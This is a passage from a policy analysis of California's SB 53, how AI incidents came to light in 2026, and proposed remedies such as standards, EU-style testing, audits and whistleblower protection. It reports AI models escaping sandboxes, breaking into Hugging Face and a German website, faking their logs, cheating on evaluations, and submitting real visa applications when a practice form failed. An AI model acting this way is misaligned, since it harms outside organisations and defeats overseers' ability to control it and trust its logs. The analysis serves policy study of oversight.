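Starting narrowly, as Bommasani and colleagues had recommended, reduces the risk that a small office receiving hundreds of trivial reports will overlook a serious one. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed.

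But a very narrow definition gives officials little evidence about whether the danger is growing. Suppose developers have 40 breakouts a year and one in 200 injures someone. If developers must report only the breakouts that cause injury, the state will receive a report in about 18% of years. If breakouts double to 80 a year, that figure rises to 33%, and the chance of no reports for two years is still about 45%. If developers had to report every breakout, officials would see the doubling within a year.

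Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work wasn't finished. By September he was more critical of the compromise. He told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, because the state could have triggered it in several ways. Nobody can test that now, although SB 1047 would at least have brought in outside auditors. Newsom's spokesperson responded that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but only the legislature can update this part of it.

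### How the public found out

The table lists the main disclosures, as described by KQED and Mission Local and in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

| When | What the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| July | An intruder had breached Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
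| July | OpenAI's models were the intruder | OpenAI |
| July | Another unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI |
| From late July | Anthropic's and Meta's models had also entered outside organisations' systems | Anthropic and Meta |
| Late August | OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs | METR and Redwood Research, with OpenAI's permission to investigate |
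| September | OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |
| September | There had been six more incidents at OpenAI | OpenAI |
| October | An Anthropic model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website | Anthropic |

In the visa case Hoefer describes, which was milder than a hack, Anthropic had told its model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. It did this repeatedly in May and August. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, along with several other unintended actions by its models.

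This list gives opponents of mandates some support. Companies disclosed a good deal that the law did not require, including embarrassing incidents, sometimes before anyone outside the company had discovered them.

Hugging Face, the victim of the largest attack, was the first to disclose it. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's case, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A company with weaker security than Hugging Face's might be unable to raise the alarm if a model broke into it. KQED points to a gap in California law, which requires companies to disclose data breaches they suffer but doesn't require developers to disclose when their models break into other companies.

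Companies also control what a voluntary disclosure covers. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Members of Congress demanded key records from the company, with little success. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), at the end of November companies decided how, when and what to report after a breakout.

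A broader reporting duty might have given the state an early warning. If the irregular activity in May had counted as an incident, SB 53's 15-day limit would have required a report by mid-June, before the period that the investigators examined. Officials might not have understood the report or been able to act on it.

Companies can also report only the incidents they notice, so one that monitors its tests poorly can comply fully with a reporting law and tell the state nothing. Some of the incidents at other developers came to light because OpenAI's case prompted those developers to look. OpenAI was only then introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin.

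On 21 August OpenAI proposed a remedy for part of this problem. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and it wanted developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

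That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not the incidents in which one model posted to GitHub and another filed visa applications. In both, a model did something its developer had not intended, but neither incident is known to have compromised anyone's confidential information. Harmless failures like these are among the most useful events to count for a policymaker who wants early warning.

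Matias and Zhang argue that reporting must also extend beyond frontier models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Legislators foresaw something like this when they wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

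OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack on Hugging Face, which California's law did not require it to report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, and the public did not learn of the attack from the notification. The GovAI report concludes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

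### What only officials can see

SB 53 may have produced evidence that nobody outside government knows about. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are the channel best suited to the events of 2026, since OpenAI's models escaped during internal testing. A summary could have warned officials that models were becoming harder to contain. However, the statutory text that Cal OES quotes on its website requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that has not assessed a particular danger has nothing to summarise.

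The California Legislature exempted these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests, so a company may be franker in them than if rivals and journalists could read them. But this confidentiality also removes most of the reputational pressure, because customers can't avoid a developer, or employees leave it, over a report they will never see.

Confidentiality also means that outsiders cannot check whether officials use the information well. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to the legislature but does not require it to. If she could not tell after seven months whether companies were complying, the confidential channels had done little to inform legislators.

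Legislators also changed who receives the incident reports. In the July 2025 version of the bill, developers would have sent them to the Attorney General, who can sue, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of that version. By September the recipient was the Office of Emergency Services, according to a later Assembly analysis. An emergency office is a sensible choice for responding to a disaster, but a less obvious one for comparing developers' conduct over several years and working out what a new rule should contain.

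The public will first see the incident reports through the anonymised annual summary that the state must publish from 2027. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* showed no report on SB 53 in August 2026, as expected before the deadline. The law does not require the state to publish a similar account of the internal-use summaries.

The first incident summary could falsely reassure readers who do not know how narrowly the state interprets the definition of a critical safety incident. It may record few or no such incidents for 2026, even though AI models broke into several real organisations that year. The summary will also leave out companies' names, so customers and investors will not be able to use it to tell careful developers from careless ones.

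### What moved California's government

California Governor Newsom's own documents are the best evidence of what influenced him. His *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, refers to "revelations" that AI agents had defeated companies' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and to apparent attempts by individuals to create biological weapons with AI products. It orders state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including a wider definition of critical safety incident that would cover the recent cases.

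That was nine weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. The recommendations followed on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations include more incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. One reason the Governor's announcement gave was the "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped their test environments.

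This is good evidence that information held by AI companies can change policy once it comes out, but much weaker evidence that the disclosures required by SB 53 do so. Newsom mentioned the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file under state law, but only to ask whether an independent body should verify them. He did not cite any information from them.

Vivid events may persuade people when documents do not. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes in a commentary that METR had reported a few months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. METR's finding was evidence of the same tendency that led OpenAI's agents to look for the answers to their test, but a governor acted only after there was a real victim.

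There were also other pressures. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had called for slower development and outside monitoring. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) describes the September order as a response to growing public alarm and notes that Newsom is likely to run for president in 2028. The disclosures helped create that alarm, but nobody can say whether they would have led to the order without the other pressures.

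Confidential information may have influenced policy in ways the public record does not show. The Government Operations Agency, which prepared the November recommendations, consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the internal-use summaries. If the summaries shaped that office's advice, SB 53 achieved more than outsiders can see. The summaries may also have contained little of use.

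None of the proposed changes had become law by early December. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that Newsom planned another order so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

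The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in the same month as the recommendations, reaches a compatible conclusion. It lists how to sort incident information among the choices California must make in implementing SB 53, and argues that the state will have to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. This concession carries some weight because Singer also helped write the California report that recommended the narrow start.

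### Washington and the other states

The federal government reacted to Anthropic's visa case within days. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Here too, the government's response followed a disclosure by the company, not one made through SB 53.

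SB 53 has influenced policy in other states mainly as a model for legislation, and *Trust but Verify* credits it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so companies' disclosures under SB 53 could not have informed the original vote. Such disclosures had been public for months when Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, but the similarity between the laws does not show that Illinois legislators learned anything from the disclosures.

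Similarly, a California State Assembly analysis of a 2026 bill on safety standards lists SB 53 among the existing laws. New bills build on the statute, but lawmakers can do that without reading any of the disclosed frameworks.

SB 53 is the clearest case of developers' safety reports shaping a law. The working group behind it drew on warnings that OpenAI and Google had voluntarily published about their own models. Those findings reached legislators because Governor Newsom had asked scholars to say what the evidence meant for policy. The experts who advised on the 2026 recommendations had a similar task, but Newsom's order gave the agencies only two months to complete the work.

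## Would standards and independent checks repair the weaknesses?

Newsom's November recommendations include state safety standards and independent testing, which critics of SB 53 had wanted from the start. The two sides differ over how much verification a law should require and how soon, but few people on either side reject it outright. The working group asked for it under the phrase "trust but verify", and business groups mostly object to its timing and cost. The proposed remedies address different failures, so a legislature that adopts only one will leave other weaknesses in place.

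### Asking every developer the same questions

A common template is the easiest remedy. Each developer would state which version of the model it tested, how many tests it ran, how many attempts it allowed and what it left out, so readers could compare companies' reports. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that such a document is feasible. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and drew mainly on the EU's code of practice, with some material from SB 53.

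Companies filling in a template tend to answer its questions and omit dangers that its designers did not foresee. A compulsory template would also weaken one of California's possible defences in court, which is that SB 53 lets developers describe their practices in their own terms.

A duty to publish test methods and all results, including bad ones, addresses selective reporting. Methods matter because the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on how the developer counts successes. If a model breaks into a practice network in 10% of its attempts, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting in. Readers therefore need to know that the 10% refers to a single attempt.

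Publishing a test in full can spoil it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. Some details would also help attackers, so developers could send those to an agency in confidence. Searching thoroughly for problems makes a developer look worse, so the disclosure duty works best with a minimum standard for how thorough the search must be.

### Naming a standard

Technical standards address weak tests and convenient thresholds. SB 53 names none, and Illinois's new law copies its wording on the subject.

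Critics usually object that a test written into law will soon be obsolete, and that companies will train their models to pass it. The EU's code requires "state-of-the-art" methods to avoid this, so the duty becomes stricter as the science improves. But a developer and a regulator may disagree about what the state of the art is, and a company can't be sure that it has complied until they settle the matter.

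### One hacking test under two sets of rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

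Suppose a developer tests how well its new model can hack by letting it attack a simulated company network. With basic tools and a small computing budget, the model takes over the network in 2 of 40 attempts, or 5%. With better tools and ten times the budget, it would succeed in 18 of 40, or 45%.

Under SB 53, the developer may write in its framework that it will use the small budget and accept any success rate below 10%. The model then passes, and the developer does not have to run the stronger test. The developer must summarise the assessment and the result in its transparency report, where it may state that no outside evaluators took part.

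A reader can check whether the report covers the test that the framework promised. An expert could also try to repeat the test on the released model, although safeguards and the company's terms of service may make that difficult. Neither could learn from the two documents that a better-equipped attacker would succeed nine times as often. If the developer ran the stronger test and hid the result, it might be breaking the ban on misleading statements, but someone would have to discover the hidden result.

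The Code requires much more work before release. The developer must identify the risk, gather information from outside the company, test the model, work out how harm could occur, and estimate how large the risk is. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

The Code also sets a minimum standard for the test itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities, and these methods must match what likely attackers could do. Examples include giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. If attackers could plausibly use the larger budget, the developer would find it hard to justify stopping at 2 of 40.

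Independent external evaluators must also test the model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exemptions. A developer may skip external testing if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could apply often while there are few evaluators.

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
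|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The developer describes how it defines them | The developer defines risk tiers, justifies them, and says what safeguards each tier needs |
| Strength of the test | The developer decides | At least the state of the art, matched to likely attackers |
| Outside testing | Optional, but the developer reports how much there was | Compulsory, with two exemptions |
| Who gets the fuller account | Nobody outside the company | The European AI Office, part of the Commission |
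| What the public can check | Whether the report matches the framework, and partly whether the model behaves as described | Much the same, from summaries |
| What officials can check | The published documents, unless they investigate or sue | The unredacted framework and the developer's report on its measures |

The Code also requires developers to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. SB 53 has no such requirement, though the forecast would help legislators decide how quickly to act.

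The EU's version would produce better evidence about this model, but mainly for officials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California requires public reports, while the comparable EU rules send disclosures directly to regulators. A journalist in Sacramento may therefore read as much about the hacking test as one in Brussels. The EU's approach depends on the AI Office having enough skilled staff to notice a weak test and the will to act on it.

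Companies still choose their own tiers under the Code, so they can still make self-serving assessments, though these are harder to defend. There has also been little time to see how firmly officials apply the rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and recall them were due to begin only on 2 August 2026.

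California could combine the two approaches by keeping its public reports and asking for the fuller European document in confidence. Developers that follow the Code have to prepare that document anyway, so giving California a copy would take little extra work.

### What auditors will examine in Illinois

Audits address the lack of any routine check on whether a company's claims are true. Legislators removed them from SB 53, and CSIS reports that New York's lawmakers removed them from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois kept them in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the $500 million revenue threshold after that date has 90 days before the duty applies.

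The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that requires the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries of risk from internal use, and that bans misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the audit does not directly cover it.

The ban on misleading statements may be the most valuable part of the audit's scope. To judge whether a company has misled the public about catastrophic risk, an auditor will sometimes have to compare its claims with its test records. In the hacking example, an auditor who found an unreported result of 18 in 40 would have good reason to object to a claim that the model is a weak hacker. But the auditor would have no such record to check if the developer had never run the stronger test.

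Auditors must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may make them read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls and explain how the auditor worked. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state also receives the redacted copy.

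Under the law, auditors should follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover matters like evidence and independence, but they don't specify how dangerous a model may be or which tests a careful developer would run.

Skipping the audit is itself a violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose audits raised the state's chance of discovering a serious breach from 5% to 60%. The maximum expected penalty for a first violation would rise from $50,000 to $600,000. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue will probably worry more about the published finding than the fine, since $600,000 is 0.006% of that revenue.

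### California's audit laws do not require frontier developers to have audits

On 9 September 2026 Newsom approved two bills on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. Neither statute requires a developer to undergo an audit, though a CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests otherwise.

AB 1405, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors who assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law, for any AI system and any size of company. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer or conduct these audits. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards", to the extent that appropriate ones exist, and tell the company what they could not assess.

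SB 813 creates a more demanding status for auditors, the "independent verification organization". By 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for applicants, including expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require AI developers or users to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

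| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Large frontier developers | Auditors of AI systems | A state agency, and organisations that seek designation |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the law's disclosure section | Controls needed to comply with state law | Risks of an AI system or model |
| Standard | Generally accepted auditing standards | Widely recognised industry standards, where they exist | Methods the organisation proposes, under criteria the agency will set |
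| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Main date | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2028 |

A developer might still volunteer for an audit, hoping it would help in court. Under SB 813, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case. An earlier version of the bill would have helped developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that courts would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason both to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier.

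Legislators also dropped a state commission that would have written the standards. The California State Assembly's analysis of the earlier version describes two levels of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that go well beyond it. The final law instead has the agency convene working groups to help identify standards, whose members include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

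WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that another new California law, SB 1119, requires companion chatbot operators to undergo independent child safety audits. The state has so far prepared a supply of auditors for frontier developers but has not required those developers to use them.

### Whether the auditors would be any good

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that AB 1405 was "premature". According to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, she argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a register without them would produce audits of doubtful quality and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared AI audits to the financial statement audits that businesses depend on.

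The comparison with financial auditing supports Bennett's case as much as Ellerveld's. Financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules to sums of money, while an AI auditor has no agreed rule for deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The objection is much weaker for factual questions. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to establish whether a company ran the test it described on the version it later released and reported the right score.

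Audits also cost money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites an estimate that running the scheme in an earlier draft of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors covered that cost, each would pay annual fees of $100,000 to $200,000, which could exclude the small specialist groups that know most about testing frontier models.

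The developer will also choose and pay its auditor. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer can still hire a different auditor next year. There are only a handful of large frontier developers, and an auditor with four clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this worry is justified and that better rules can help. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a trial published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, some auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Illinois has adopted none of the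 three changes. Repeat checks would be harder to arrange for AI, because judging a model is harder than measuring smoke, but a state could assign auditors and collect the fees without any advance in AI science.

California's rules on auditor independence weakened in one respect as AB 1405 moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It does bar auditors from judging their own work, and it keeps a client's former staff off an audit for a year if they had a material role in what the auditor is examining.

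The most serious objection is that an audit may confirm only that a company kept a vague promise. In the earlier example, a compliance auditor would report a departure by the company that promised six safeguards and put five in place, but might give a clean report to the rival that promised two and delivered both. Audits make broken promises easier to detect, so they strengthen the incentive to promise little. They would do more good if the law set a minimum for the promises, or if auditors had to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The second option would face Bennett's objection about immature standards.

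### People who could contradict the company

Legal protection for good-faith research would let outsiders test released models without risking a ban or a lawsuit. Illinois's act, like SB 53, does not provide it.

Both laws remove a small obstacle to outside testing. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can let researchers test a model early without first publishing a transparency report.

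Legal protection for researchers would cost public money only when disputes reached court, but it could make security harder because a researcher trying to extract weapon instructions looks much like a criminal doing the same thing. The law could require researchers to identify themselves in advance and to warn the developer before publishing a dangerous flaw. Even so, protected researchers could test only the systems they can access, which usually excludes unreleased models and versions without safeguards.

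Employees have access to information that researchers lack, but SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed this group.

California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations, so the word "illusion" is too strong. But when a specific and substantial danger to the public breaks no law, SB 53 protects a member of the risk team who reports it and not a programmer on another team who does the same. Many of the worst dangers may be legal, since SB 53 leaves so much to the company's discretion.

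For the employees it covers, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects reports about any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold. This is broader than the scope of the bill's incident-reporting rules. Courts may order a temporary halt to retaliation and award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins.

Illinois copied California's narrow definition of a covered employee. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act adds the state's emergency management agency to those who may receive reports. But it omits California's special rules on the burden of proof and lawyers' fees, so employees must rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act.

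Extending the protection to all employees and contractors would probably bring more mistaken complaints and put trade secrets at slightly greater risk. Both problems look small, since the law protects only reports made with reasonable cause and does not protect leaks to the press. Extending it is also one of the few remedies that does not depend on progress in the science of testing.

### Did disclosure have to come first?

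Supporters of SB 53 can argue that nobody could have written good standards without first seeing what developers do. The EU Code offers some support for this. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches individual safety measures in the Code's third draft with relevant passages from AI companies' public documents, so much of what the drafters proposed had some precedent in published practice.

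But the companies had published those documents voluntarily, and the Commission released the final Code in July 2025, before California had passed SB 53. A standard of this kind therefore did not require a public mandate, though a mandate may be needed to keep companies publishing the documents. Illinois's audit rule is weaker evidence on either side, since the legislature passed it within months of SB 53 taking effect and took most of the bill's other terms from SB 53.

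The answer also depends on the kind of standard. Simple reporting rules needed no earlier disclosure, but officials would need to know far more to decide how often a model may succeed at hacking before its developer must withhold it. The Code leaves those thresholds to the companies, which suggests voluntary disclosure had not given its drafters enough evidence to set them.

SB 813's working groups could provide a better test of whether mandated disclosure helps produce standards, because the agency must report their findings to the legislature. If those findings draw on what companies published under SB 53, supporters will have an example. If the groups rely instead on their members' own knowledge and on tests that companies never published, California could have convened them in 2025 without waiting for the disclosures.
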